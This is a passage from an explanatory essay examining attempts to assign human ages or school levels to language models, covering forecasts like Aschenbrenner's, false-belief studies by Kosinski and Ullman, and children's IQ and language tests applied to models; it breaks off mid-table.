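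The best defence of the ages is that Aschenbrenner's argument was never meant to rely on them much. He called the comparison "difficult and flawed" and "highly imperfect", and warned that the error bars on his forecast were large. Without the ages, the trends in compute and efficiency would still make a strong case that models were about to get much better. But he needs the ages to describe how capable those models would be. He asks what will happen if models cover the gap between preschooler and high schooler once more, and his answer, "PhDs", depends on the labels. Kannegieter complains about this habit of admitting that the comparison is flawed and then continuing to use it.

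Aschenbrenner could have reached the same conclusion without ages by comparing models' scores on GPQA with the human baseline, which is about 80% for specialists. Models had reached 60% and were improving quickly, so he expected them to beat the benchmark "in the next generation or two". This prediction is narrower than a jump from high school to a PhD, and anyone could check it later.

### From high school to "PhD-level"

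A few days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, made a similar comparison at Dartmouth College. She called GPT-3 "maybe toddler-level", according to Digital Trends, and GPT-4 more like a smart high schooler. Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, reported that she predicted PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks. When asked for a date, she said "a year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

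When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it promised "expert-level intelligence" in its written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). On the livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and described "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", according to Pique Newsmagazine's *OpenAI releases GPT-5*. He left out Murati's qualifier, "specific tasks". A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. The BBC article also includes Altman's account of the earlier models, which doesn't match Murati's or the essay's.

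| Model | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Murati, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | preschooler | – | – |
| GPT-3 | elementary schooler | toddler | high school student |
| GPT-4 | smart high schooler | smart high schooler | college student |
| Next | PhD or expert by 2027 | PhD for specific tasks in about 18 months | PhD-level expert in any topic (GPT-5) |

All three had worked at OpenAI, and they placed GPT-3 at anywhere from about two to about sixteen years old. If a toddler is two, an elementary schooler eight, a high school student sixteen or seventeen and a college student twenty, the implied pace of development over the roughly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is five times a child's by Murati's labels, three times by Aschenbrenner's and only slightly faster than a child's by Altman's. Altman said that talking to GPT-3 "felt" like talking to a high school student,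 and he may well have been reporting his impression accurately, but impressions that differ by fourteen years can't be the starting point for a calculation.

In September 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it was "a nonsense" for competitors to call their systems "PhD intelligences". In the interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he said the systems had some capabilities at PhD level but weren't capable in general. With the right phrasing, he said, anyone could get a chatbot to make simple mistakes in high school maths or counting. Hassabis had a commercial reason to play down his rivals' products, but he was talking about chatbots in general, which include his own company's.

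His standard for a truly general system was PhD-level performance across the board. GPQA results for scientists outside their own fields show that no person meets it. "PhD-level" can mean as good as a specialist in that specialist's own field, which a benchmark can test, or as good as every specialist at once, which goes far beyond any PhD. Neither meaning covers the other things we expect of an adult with a doctorate, such as counting correctly. This is the problem of uneven profiles, in which a model compares far better with people on some tasks than on others.

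### The forecast in late 2026

The forecast of fast progress has held up well. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports that by May 2026 GPT-5 had scored 88.4% on the hardest part of GPQA and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3%, both well above the specialists' score of about 80%. GPT-5 came out fourteen months after Murati's talk, so her narrower claim about specific tasks came true on time for this benchmark. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the *New Yorker* as saying that several of the essay's predictions have come true, including that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks.

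Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that AI company leaders were the main group who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Some forecasts did predict faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, described AI research becoming largely automated during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

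Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away. In a November 2026 letter to his fund's investors, he predicted about three years' worth of progress in 2027 alone, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*. His next date is in the headline of Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. Both predictions can be stated without comparing AI to a student at a particular school level.

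This record is good evidence for the trends but not for the ages. Murati and Altman differed by fourteen years on GPT-3's equivalent age, yet both of their progressions ended at a PhD. The reviewer who worried about long-term planning thought AI was developing at about the same pace as a child, not three times as fast, but also suspected that a smart high schooler was closer to a junior AI researcher than the essay assumed. These two differences roughly offset each other, so the reviewer's date was close to the essay's.

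Whether GPT-2 was like a preschooler depends on what GPT-2 could do in 2019 and what preschoolers can do, not on whether AI progress continued past 2024. To find out, someone would have had to give both the same test.

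## Language models scored against children on false-belief tests

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested GPT-2, several versions of GPT-3 and some other language models on false-belief stories, which psychologists have told to young children since the 1980s. GPT-2, Aschenbrenner's "preschooler", solved virtually none, although many real four-year-olds can solve them. The newest model solved more than nine in ten, and Kosinski put it at the level of nine-year-olds in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). This age has a firmer basis than a school level on a chart, because both the children and the model had test scores. But the children had taken a different version of the test, and other researchers had marked it by a different rule.

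### Maxi's chocolate

A false-belief task uses a story to test whether the answerer can predict what a mistaken person will think or do. In the best-known one, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The answerer must then say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

The correct answer is that Maxi will look in the cupboard, where he put the chocolate, because he didn't see his mother move it to the drawer. Four- and five-year-olds often get this right. Most three-year-olds choose the drawer, too consistently to be guessing. Testers usually also ask where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it, to check that the child has followed the story. To answer correctly, the child has to keep Maxi's belief separate from what the child knows. Psychologists therefore take the right answer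 as evidence of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people.

Another version uses a crayon box with sweets inside. The child looks in the box and then has to say what Mary, who has not looked, will think it contains.

### Forty new stories

Maxi's story may be in a language model's training text, so Kosinski had research assistants write forty new stories without telling them his hypothesis. Twenty were like Maxi's story and twenty were like the crayon box story. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside the bag, and she reads the label.

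Kosinski gave the model the story and the start of a sentence, then recorded which word it produced next. One sentence was about what is really in the bag, and another was about what Sam believes is in it. A third tested the belief indirectly, saying that Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating a food that the model had to name. For this sentence, Davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, gave "chocolate" a probability of 82% and "popcorn" 14%. To solve a story, a model had to complete all three sentences correctly, both in the original version and with the two foods swapped, for a total of six correct answers.

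He also checked whether the model was just reacting to how often each word appeared. When he shuffled the words of the popcorn story 10,000 times, davinci-003 gave the right pattern of answers in about 3% of cases, which is less than it would get by picking a food at random. When he gave it the original story one sentence at a time, "chocolate" became the likely ending only after the story had mentioned the label and said that Sam could not see inside. These checks are good evidence that the model used the content of the story, but they don't show whether it used anything like an idea of what Sam thinks.

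### One score, several ages

In the February version of Kosinski's paper, davinci-002 solved 70% of the stories, which he matched to seven-year-olds, and davinci-003 solved 93%, which he matched to nine-year-olds. Kosinski revised the paper after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. In the revised version, davinci-002 still solved 70%, but he now matched that score to six-year-olds. Davinci-003 solved 90%, which he matched to seven-year-olds. Davinci-001, the first of the large GPT-3 models he tested, went from about 30% to about 40%, which he now compared to children of three and a half. GPT-4 solved 95%, better than seven-year-olds.

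The ages assigned to the models fell mainly because Kosinski compared the models with a different group of children. He took the first set of ages from a 2012 study in which five-year-olds scored 43%. He took the second set from Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001). *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* pooled 178 studies from several countries, and in it a score of 43% corresponds to an age of about three and a half.

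Wellman and colleagues also fitted a curve to their results, which makes it possible to check the ages. It has the same S shape as the Elo and Rasch formulas, with age in place of ability. If p is the share of false-belief questions that children answer correctly, then:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.09 × (age in months) − 3.96

| Score | Kosinski, February 2023 | Kosinski, later versions | Age on the fitted curve |
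|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 5 | 3½ | 3 years 5 months |
| 70% | 7 | 6 | 4 years 5 months |
| 75% | – | 6 | 4 years 8 months |
| 90% | – | 7 | 5 years 8 months |
| 93% | 9 | – | 6 years 1 month |

Wellman and colleagues' curve gives about the same ages as Kosinski for low scores but younger ages for higher ones. The difference matters most at 75%, GPT-4's score in the published study, which Kosinski matched to six-year-olds. Wellman and colleagues give 74.6% for children of 56 months, who are not yet five. On their curve, six-year-olds score about 93%.

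Even a correct reading of the curve would hide a lot of variation. At 44 months, when American children get half the questions right, Australian children get 69% and Japanese children 40%. If the tester says that Maxi's mother moved the chocolate to trick him, the expected score at that age rises from 50% to 66%. An evaluator could therefore change the age assigned to a model by more than a year by choosing a different group of children or telling the story differently.

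### Sixteen answers for one point

Reviewers asked for a stricter test, so the version published in the journal PNAS, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), adds three true-belief controls to each false-belief story. These are nearly identical stories in which the character is not mistaken, so a model that always assumes the character is wrong will fail them. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, which makes eight scenarios, and the model must complete two sentences for each. It gets credit for the task only if all sixteen answers are right.

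Davinci-003, which Kosinski had earlier compared with nine-year-olds, solved 20% of the tasks under this rule, though the model itself had not changed. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo also solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%.

Much of a drop like this comes from requiring every answer in a series to be right. If a model gets each answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n answers in a row right with probability pⁿ. A model with a 90% chance of getting each answer right would get sixteen in a row right about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

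| Answers that must all be right | Success at 90% per answer | Success by guessing between two words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 6 | 53% | 1.6% |
| 16 | 19% | 0.002% |

Davinci-003 solved 20% of the tasks, which is about what we would expect from a model that gets 90% of its answers right. GPT-4 would need to get about 98% of its answers right to solve 75% of the tasks.

After Kosinski corrected the stories on the reviewers' advice, davinci-003 solved 60% of them without the true-belief controls and 20% with them. He treats the drop from 60% to 20% as a sign that the controls catch models that rely on superficial patterns. But the false-belief story and its reversal account for only four of the sixteen answers, so a model equally reliable on all sixteen would fall from 60% to 0.6⁴, or 13%, if its errors were independent. Davinci-003 did slightly better than that. Errors are not really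 independent, since a model that misreads one story will probably misread its near-copies too. Still, the drop alone is weak evidence that the controls were especially hard for davinci-003.

### How the studies scored the children

Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis used the share of false-belief questions that children answered correctly, and did not require a child to get sixteen answers right. A child who answered one question about Maxi correctly counted as 100%. Nearly all of the questions offered two choices, so a child who guessed at random would be right about half the time.

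The low scores are especially hard to compare. Children who score 43% do slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Davinci-001 solved about 40% of stories, but each story required six right answers, which takes about 86% accuracy per answer if errors are independent. Kosinski matched the model to these children because the percentages were close.

The studies also treated control questions differently for children and models. Researchers often dropped a child who couldn't say where the chocolate really was, but a model that made the same mistake stayed in the data and received no credit for the task. This probably had little effect on the children's averages, because in the studies that Wellman and colleagues relied on most, researchers dropped only about 3% of children, and the rest answered 98% of the control questions correctly. But control questions only check memory and attention,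 so they are much easier than true-belief stories, which the meta-analysis did not require children to solve.

Kosinski said that his test was harder in some ways than the children's. The models had no puppets or pictures, had to solve several variants of each task, and had to produce a word where children often answer yes or no. A task counted as solved only if all sixteen answers were right. If six-year-olds got 90% of the answers right and their errors were independent, they would solve only about 19% of the tasks under this rule, far fewer than GPT-4.

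Real children might do even worse. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues argue in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* that many young children pass false-belief tasks by a shortcut. The children reason that Maxi didn't see the chocolate being moved, so he doesn't know where it is, so he will get it wrong. A child who reasons this way can fail a true-belief story, in which Maxi is right even though he isn't looking at the chocolate. The sixteen-answer rule would give such a child no credit.

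The scoring rule therefore makes GPT-4 look younger than a fair comparison would, while equating its 75% score with age six makes it look older. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to give children all eight scenarios and mark them as strictly as the models. Kosinski instead compared his results with those from past studies of children.

### Small changes to the stories

Within weeks of Kosinski's first version, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman took two of its stories and changed details that should change the answer. His paper, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), used the same model as Kosinski, davinci-003, and the same sentence-completion method. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The last column of the table shows the probability the model assigned to the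 wrong answer when completing a sentence about what the character believes.

| Change to the story | Right answer | Wrong answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | not chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam what is in the bag | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | box | 94% |
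| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% |

Ullman also used a second, less direct sentence for each story. Across both sets, the model preferred the wrong answer on fifteen of the sixteen sentences. The exception was in the transparent bag story, where it correctly had Sam looking forward to popcorn. Ullman had first reported this as a failure too, then found an extra space between two words in his text. With the extra space, the model chose chocolate, whereas a child who hears the story aloud can't be affected by a typing error.

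He argued that failures like these should count for more than an average. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly and then completely fails at 213 × 261, it would be misleading to say it can multiply with 99% accuracy. It more likely memorised the easy answers.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested more models on a wider range of tasks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. The models showed some ability to reason about mental states, but it was not robust, and they did much worse on stories altered to defeat shortcuts. The researchers warned against drawing conclusions from a few examples or from psychological tests designed for people.

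Kosinski replied that Ullman had chosen two of the forty tasks and written eight variations that the model failed, too few to estimate how often it fails in general. He added that a wrong answer can have other causes. A child may miss a question on an intelligence test only because they don't know the word "regatta", and davinci-003 may not have understood what "transparent" means.

The point about numbers is fair, and Ullman says he did not list every case he tried. He also didn't give the altered stories to children, so we don't know how many six-year-olds would get them all right. The point about transparency is weaker, because it applies to only two of the eight changes and doesn't explain why the model predicted that Sam would believe a false label she had written herself. Kosinski's own true-belief controls are in effect a larger and more systematic version of Ullman's experiment, and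 GPT-4's 75% on them shows that the next generation of models avoided many of these errors.

### Whether the test measures the same thing in a model

Kosinski argued that the models either had something like theory of mind or had solved the stories without it. In the second case, he argued, psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research on children, because children might also be solving the stories without it.

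Ullman thinks we can reject both conclusions. People judge a mind by what they know of how it works as well as by its answers. We can ignore a recorded message that tells us to have a nice day, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words. Psychologists also know a good deal about children before they ask them about Maxi. Children have heard far less language than a model has read, and there is reason to think their minds are built differently. A right answer can therefore be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but poor evidence of it in a model.

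Across many experiments, Wellman and colleagues found that it makes no significant difference to children's scores whether Maxi is a doll, a drawing or a real person, or whether the tester asks where he will look or what he thinks. Scores rise with age in every country they examined. This stability suggests that the answers depend on how children understand belief rather than on some feature of one story. Researchers have to look for the same stability in models, and davinci-003 lacked it, since its answer could depend on a space in its prompt.

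Across the eleven models in the later version of Kosinski's paper, scores on the two types of story had a correlation of 0.98, which he takes as evidence that a single ability underlies both. However, the models range from GPT-1, which solved none of the tasks, to GPT-4. Scores on almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across such a range, just as height and vocabulary do in a group that includes both toddlers and adults.

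Psychologists have discussed Maxi and the crayon box in print for about forty years. A model can therefore learn the pattern of these stories from its training text, even if that text doesn't include the new ones. Kosinski answers that some exposure is unavoidable and that children also seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories. He also argues that a memorised ending would not help with the true-belief controls. That is a good argument against simple copying, but it weakens over time. Ullman noted that later models can train on altered stories once they are public. His eight stories have been online since February 2023, so a 2026 model that solves them may have been trained on them.

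Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend borrowing from animal research. Scientists who study whether chimpanzees understand what others know have spent decades designing experiments that rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and they combine several kinds of evidence. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that Kosinski included some controls but ask for more.

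Researchers disagree partly about what the test is for. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out that some want to know whether a model behaves as people do, and others whether it arrives at its answers in the same way. Kosinski argues that behaviour matters most in practice, because a machine that can predict what people believe will be better at advising and deceiving them, however it works internally. This is a good reason to test models on false beliefs, but a weaker reason to express the result as an age, because a reader who hears "six-year-old" will expect the model to succeed and fail where a six-year-old does.

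### After GPT-4

Later studies addressed some of these problems by giving people and models the same tests. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) compared eleven models with children aged seven to ten on harder tests, including stories about what one person thinks another believes. Models trained to follow instructions often did better than the children. Because the children took the tests too, the comparison doesn't rely on ages from older studies, but it doesn't show how the models got their answers.

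*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared language models with 1,907 people on a larger set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but it did poorly at spotting a faux pas, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know something. Llama 2, a model from Meta, beat people only on the faux pas test. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know, they found that Llama 2's high score did not reflect better understanding, possibly because it tended to assume ignorance whatever the story said. GPT-4 could make the inference but was reluctant to commit to a conclusion, so it scored lower than Llama 2 despite understanding the stories better.

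By 2026, researchers were asking how models solve the classic false-belief stories rather than whether they can. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes their success to a general ability to detect divergence. Such a mechanism could detect that a record no longer matches the world, whether the record is Maxi's belief about the chocolate or a photograph of the kitchen taken before his mother moved it. Psychologists have long asked the same question about children, and some have used out-of-date photographs to test whether false beliefs are especially hard for them. A general mechanism would therefore not by itself make models different from children, but it would make a right answer about Maxi weaker evidence of an understanding of people in particular.

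*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which examines what newer models do and not only how they complete a story, provides clearer evidence of a difference. It reports particular weaknesses in how models represent their own mental states. Young children don't show this gap between self and others on false-belief tasks. Wellman and colleagues compared questions about someone else's mistaken belief with questions about the child's own earlier one, such as what the child had thought was in the crayon box before opening it, and found that children scored nearly the same on both at every age. A tester can therefore use a child's answers about someone else's beliefs to predict fairly well how the child will answer about its own, but can't assume the same of a model.

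## Intelligence and language tests that assign a model an age

A false-belief test covers one skill, so the age it assigns a model is a poor guide to the age that tests of other skills would assign. Intelligence and language tests cover many skills, and their publishers have tested large samples of children at each age. Researchers have tried such tests on machines since the 1960s, when Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved picture analogies from an intelligence test. Depending on the version, it scored between slightly below the median ninth-grader and slightly above the median twelfth-grader. Half a century later, a much larger system scored at the level of a four-year-old on a different intelligence test.

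### The tester has to supply the age

That system, ConceptNet from MIT, was a database, not a language model. It stored everyday facts from web users, such as "a fawn is a deer", each linking two concepts by one of about twenty relations. A companion program ranked likely answers using about 22,000 of the best-supported concepts. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave it the verbal part of the WPPSI-III, an intelligence test for children aged four to seven, in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015).

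A psychologist normally reads the questions to a child, who answers aloud. ConceptNet couldn't take the test that way, so the researchers wrote almost 500 lines of code to turn each type of question into a list of concepts. When they found that it answered "blue" to almost every question about colour, they added a routine to prevent this. The score therefore depends partly on their code.

The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so the researchers wrote the examples in the table themselves. ConceptNet's scores are relative to those of children who have just turned four, who average 10 on each subtest with a standard deviation of 3.

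| Subtest | Example of the type of question | ConceptNet's score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | What are a pen and a pencil both? | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | Name a thing from up to three clues | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

A tester converts these results to an IQ using a table for the child's age. ConceptNet had no age, so Ohlsson and colleagues tried several. The same answers gave it a verbal IQ of 100 as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old, and 72 as a seven-year-old. Describing ConceptNet as four years old therefore means that its answers would be average for a child of that age.

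Even that result depends on which subtests the examiner counts. The rules let an examiner base the verbal IQ on three of the five subtests, as long as two come from a core group. ConceptNet's best three would put it at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds, and its worst three at the 21st.

Many of ConceptNet's wrong answers were also unlike a child's. In one practice question, the clues described an animal that has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were, in order, dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A four-year-old who doesn't know the word "lion" might say "tiger", but probably not "farm". Ohlsson and colleagues concluded that their result did not show that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They recommended children's IQ tests as a way to compare AI systems with each other.

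### Easy words failed, hard words passed

By the 2020s, language models could answer such questions in ordinary English. In *HumBEL*, Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani (2024) gave GPT-3.5 models parts of the CELF-5, an exam that speech and language specialists use with people aged five to twenty-one, and a licensed specialist assessed the answers. Most of the results are for text-davinci-002, the model that Kosinski had matched first to seven-year-olds and later to six-year-olds on false-belief stories.

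In Word Classes, the model had to choose the two words that go together best from a set of three or four. In Formulated Sentences, it had to write a sentence using one or two given words, and in Recalling Sentences, it had to repeat a sentence. The Pragmatics Profile is the specialist's record of how someone uses language socially. Sicilia and colleagues worded the questions in three ways: with the exam's own instructions, as a question to a student, and as an unfinished sentence. The table gives the age equivalents, in years and months, from the exam's norms.

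| Subtest | Exam's instructions | Question to a student | Unfinished sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Classes | 3y 2m | 5y 3m | 5y 11m |
| Word Classes, all questions asked | 7y 5m | 7y 5m | 8y 10m |
| Formulated Sentences | over 21y 5m | 12y 7m | 15y 1m |
| Recalling Sentences | over 21y 5m | over 21y 5m | over 21y 5m |
| Pragmatics Profile | – | under 3y | – |

The first two rows come from the same subtest and differ only in when the tester stops. Word Classes starts with easy words, and the tester stops after four wrong answers in a row, because a child who fails four easy questions will almost certainly fail the harder ones. The model often failed easy pairs such as "shirt" and "jacket" but matched hard ones such as "copious" and "teem". With the exam's own instructions, it got 3% of the points under the stopping rule, about one question in forty. When the tester asked every question,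 it got half of them right and scored as more than four years older.

The extreme ages in the table can also mislead. Repeating a sentence is hard for a child, who has to remember it, but the model has the sentence in its prompt. The Pragmatics Profile gives credit for gestures and for starting conversations, which a text model cannot do. Without those items, the model's score rose from 39% to 48%, still far from normal for people of any age.

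A newer model, an early ChatGPT, reached an age score of 14 years 7 months on Word Classes, more than eight years above the older model, but stayed below three on the Pragmatics Profile. The apparent change between models therefore depends on which test is considered. Sicilia and colleagues compare the older model's failures in inference and social language to those of a three-year-old at worst and a fifteen-year-old at best. They warn against reading the results as an "intellectual age" and suggest that later work use percentile ranks among people of the same age instead.

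### Turning Piaget's stages into a formula

Both of these tests came with norms for children. In *CogLM*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) instead built a test from Piaget's theory and collected their own norms. They chose ten abilities from his four stages, and more than twenty people with a background in psychology or AI wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions. One question from the first stage, which covers the first two years of life, is whether a ball is still on the table after someone covers it with a cloth. The fourth stage starts at about twelve and includes planning and reasoning from assumptions.

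Questions with few options are easier to guess, so Wang and colleagues corrected for this. If a question has k options and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is:

(c − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

On average, guessing gives 0% and answering everything correctly gives 100%. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

For the norms, 207 people aged six to twenty answered ten questions on each ability. Wang and colleagues dropped everyone who had finished in under ten minutes, which left 141. They used 80% of these, only about eight people for each year of age, to fit a formula that predicts a person's age from their average score on each stage. Still, the formula worked well on the remaining 20%, where predicted and real ages had a rank correlation of 0.94.

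The scores and ages in their results fit this version of the formula, in which S₁ to S₄ are the percentage scores for the four stages:

age ≈ 3.7 + 0.026 S₁ + 0.067 S₂ + 0.036 S₃ + 0.064 S₄

By this formula, GPT-4 was 20.0 years old, GPT-3.5-Turbo 16.1 and OPT-6.7B, a small model from Meta, 6.5. But the formula gives an age of 3.7 for pure guessing and about 23 for a perfect score. The smallest model in the study got an age of 4.8, although nobody under six had taken the test.

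The formula also lets a high score on one stage make up for a low score on another, which doesn't fit a theory in which the stages follow a fixed order. A model that answered every question from the first three stages correctly and guessed on the fourth would get an age of sixteen and a half, well into the stage it had failed. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to this, with an age of 16.1 and a score of 7% on planning. OPT-6.7B got an age of six and a half, even though it did slightly worse than guessing on questions like the one about the covered ball, which Piaget expected children to understand by age two.

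GPT-4's scores were also uneven, which the age of twenty doesn't show. Wang and colleagues report that it got 99% on reasoning from assumptions, almost the same as adults, but 59% on planning, where adults got 96%. They say that planning needs the most improvement.

### How far apart one child's skills can be

Each of these systems had an uneven profile, which an average age summarizes poorly. Under the normal rules, with the questions worded for a student, text-davinci-002 received ages of under 3, about 5, about 12½ and over 21 on the four CELF-5 subtests. If the first is counted as 3 and the last as 21 years 5 months, the average is about 10½, at least two years from all four subtest ages.

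Children have uneven profiles too, so the question is how large the differences usually are. Suppose two standard scores, counted in standard deviations, have a correlation of r across children. If the scores form bell curves, the difference between one child's two scores has a standard deviation of:

√(2(1 − r))

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is 1, so about one child in twenty has a gap of two standard deviations or more. ConceptNet's vocabulary and comprehension scores, 13 and 7, were two standard deviations apart, which is unusual for a child but not strange. An average works reasonably well for most children because those who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Shah and Varma (2025) point out in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models* that researchers comparing models with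 people have paid almost no attention to such correlations.

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gaps. Its benchmark, ChildAgentEval, has ten subtests modelled on the WISC-IV, an intelligence test for children aged six to sixteen. A model works in a web browser, where it defines words, repeats digits, completes patterns, copies block designs and matches symbols under a time limit. Human raters check the verbal answers, and age norms are used to convert the points into standard scores. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after the researchers told it to act like a thirteen-year-old.

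| Part of the test | Standard deviations from the average 13-year-old | As an IQ-type score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | +2.93 | 144 |
| Working memory | +4.73 | 171 |
| Visual and pattern reasoning | −3.20 | 52 |
| Processing speed | −3.20 | 52 |
| Overall | +0.13 | 102 |

The overall score matches an ordinary thirteen-year-old's, but every part of the profile is more than two standard deviations from average. Working memory and processing speed are almost eight standard deviations apart. Even if these abilities were unrelated in children, a gap that large would occur in about one child in fifty million.

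The exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful. Shen and colleagues wrote new tasks because the real WISC-IV questions are protected, but scored them with WISC-type norms. No group of children took the browser version, so we don't know what an average thirteen-year-old would score on it. A working memory score of 171 is also above the standard WISC-IV maximum of 160. The timed tasks may partly measure how quickly a model can operate a browser. The researchers also ran each test only once and didn't estimate how much the scores would vary.

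The general pattern is better supported, because very different tests also show uneven profiles. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, one of the hardest American high school math contests, but less than 75% on a math contest for third and fourth graders. A child with a perfect AIME score would almost never score that low on the second contest.

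### Performed age and imitated age

Shen and colleagues built ChildAgentEval mainly to test whether a model can behave like a child of a given age, as a tutoring program might need to do to predict where a young pupil will get confused. This requires distinguishing two kinds of age. A model's performed age is the age at which its best score would be average. Its imitated age is the age whose typical behaviour it can reproduce on request. An adult actor playing a six-year-old has an imitated age of six but an adult's performed age.

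The researchers told six models to act as if they were 7, 10, 13 or 16 years old. If the models had succeeded, their share of the available points would have risen with the age in the prompt. In most cases it stayed roughly flat or moved up and down. GPT-5.4's share was lower at 10 and 13 than at 7.

| Age in GPT-5.4's prompt | Share of points | Overall IQ for that age | Share of points with detailed guidance |
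|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53% | 131 | 41% |
| 10 | 49% | 120 | 42% |
| 13 | 46% | 102 | 49% |
| 16 | 52% | 103 | 50% |

The IQ fell from 131 to 103 for the same reason that ConceptNet's fell from 100 to 72. The model did about equally well each time, but its score was compared with those of older children. Its overall score was still slightly above average against the norms for sixteen-year-olds, the oldest age covered, so its performed age would be at least sixteen if one age could describe the profile in the earlier table. The test starts older children on harder questions, so the four shares don't come from exactly the same items and should be compared with some caution.

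The last column shows a second attempt, for which Shen and colleagues analysed recordings and writing by real children and used the results to set limits on the model's vocabulary, memory, reasoning and point of view. For the youngest group, for example, the limits ruled out academic concepts and required the model to explain social rules only from its own standpoint. With this guidance, GPT-5.4's share of points rose with age, from 41% to 50%. The other three leading commercial models showed the same trend, while the two smaller open models improved only slightly with age.

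GPT-5.4's imitation improved mostly in language. With guidance, it got 47% of the vocabulary points as a child of six to eight, compared with 93% when its prompt gave only an age. But it still repeated every sequence of digits perfectly, unlike a real seven-year-old. The memory limits worked better on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score for repeating digits rose from 47% in the youngest group to 100% in the oldest. Although a model can hold back a skill it has, it can't imitate a sixteen-year-old on a task it fails, and GPT-5.4 got no more than 15% on the block designs at any age, with or without guidance.

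Earlier research had found more success with imitation. *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which models produced childlike language and understanding on theory-of-mind tasks. This is compatible with the ChildAgentEval results, since the theory-of-mind tasks rely on language, where imitation works best. Shah and Varma cite conflicting evidence on whether models can take on the characters that researchers assign them.

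Mixing up the two ages can also distort an experiment. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's abilities depend on each other by using prompts to "erase" some of them in GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one case they told it to imagine being a child under two who did not yet understand that hidden objects continue to exist. Its scores on other abilities and on school mathematics also dropped. They concluded that advanced abilities in models depend on early ones, as Piaget thought they do in children. A simpler explanation is that the model was imitating a toddler, who would also get the mathematics wrong.

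### The case for testing models against development

Some psychologists still think developmental tests are the right way to study models. In *Species of Mind*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek with materials they had used for years with Greek-speaking children and students. Their main test has 85 questions on logic, mathematics, cause and effect, space and moral judgement, arranged in levels of increasing complexity. The comparison is fairer than one with borrowed norms because people had taken the same test.

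| Group or model | Whole test | Algebra | Visual and spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
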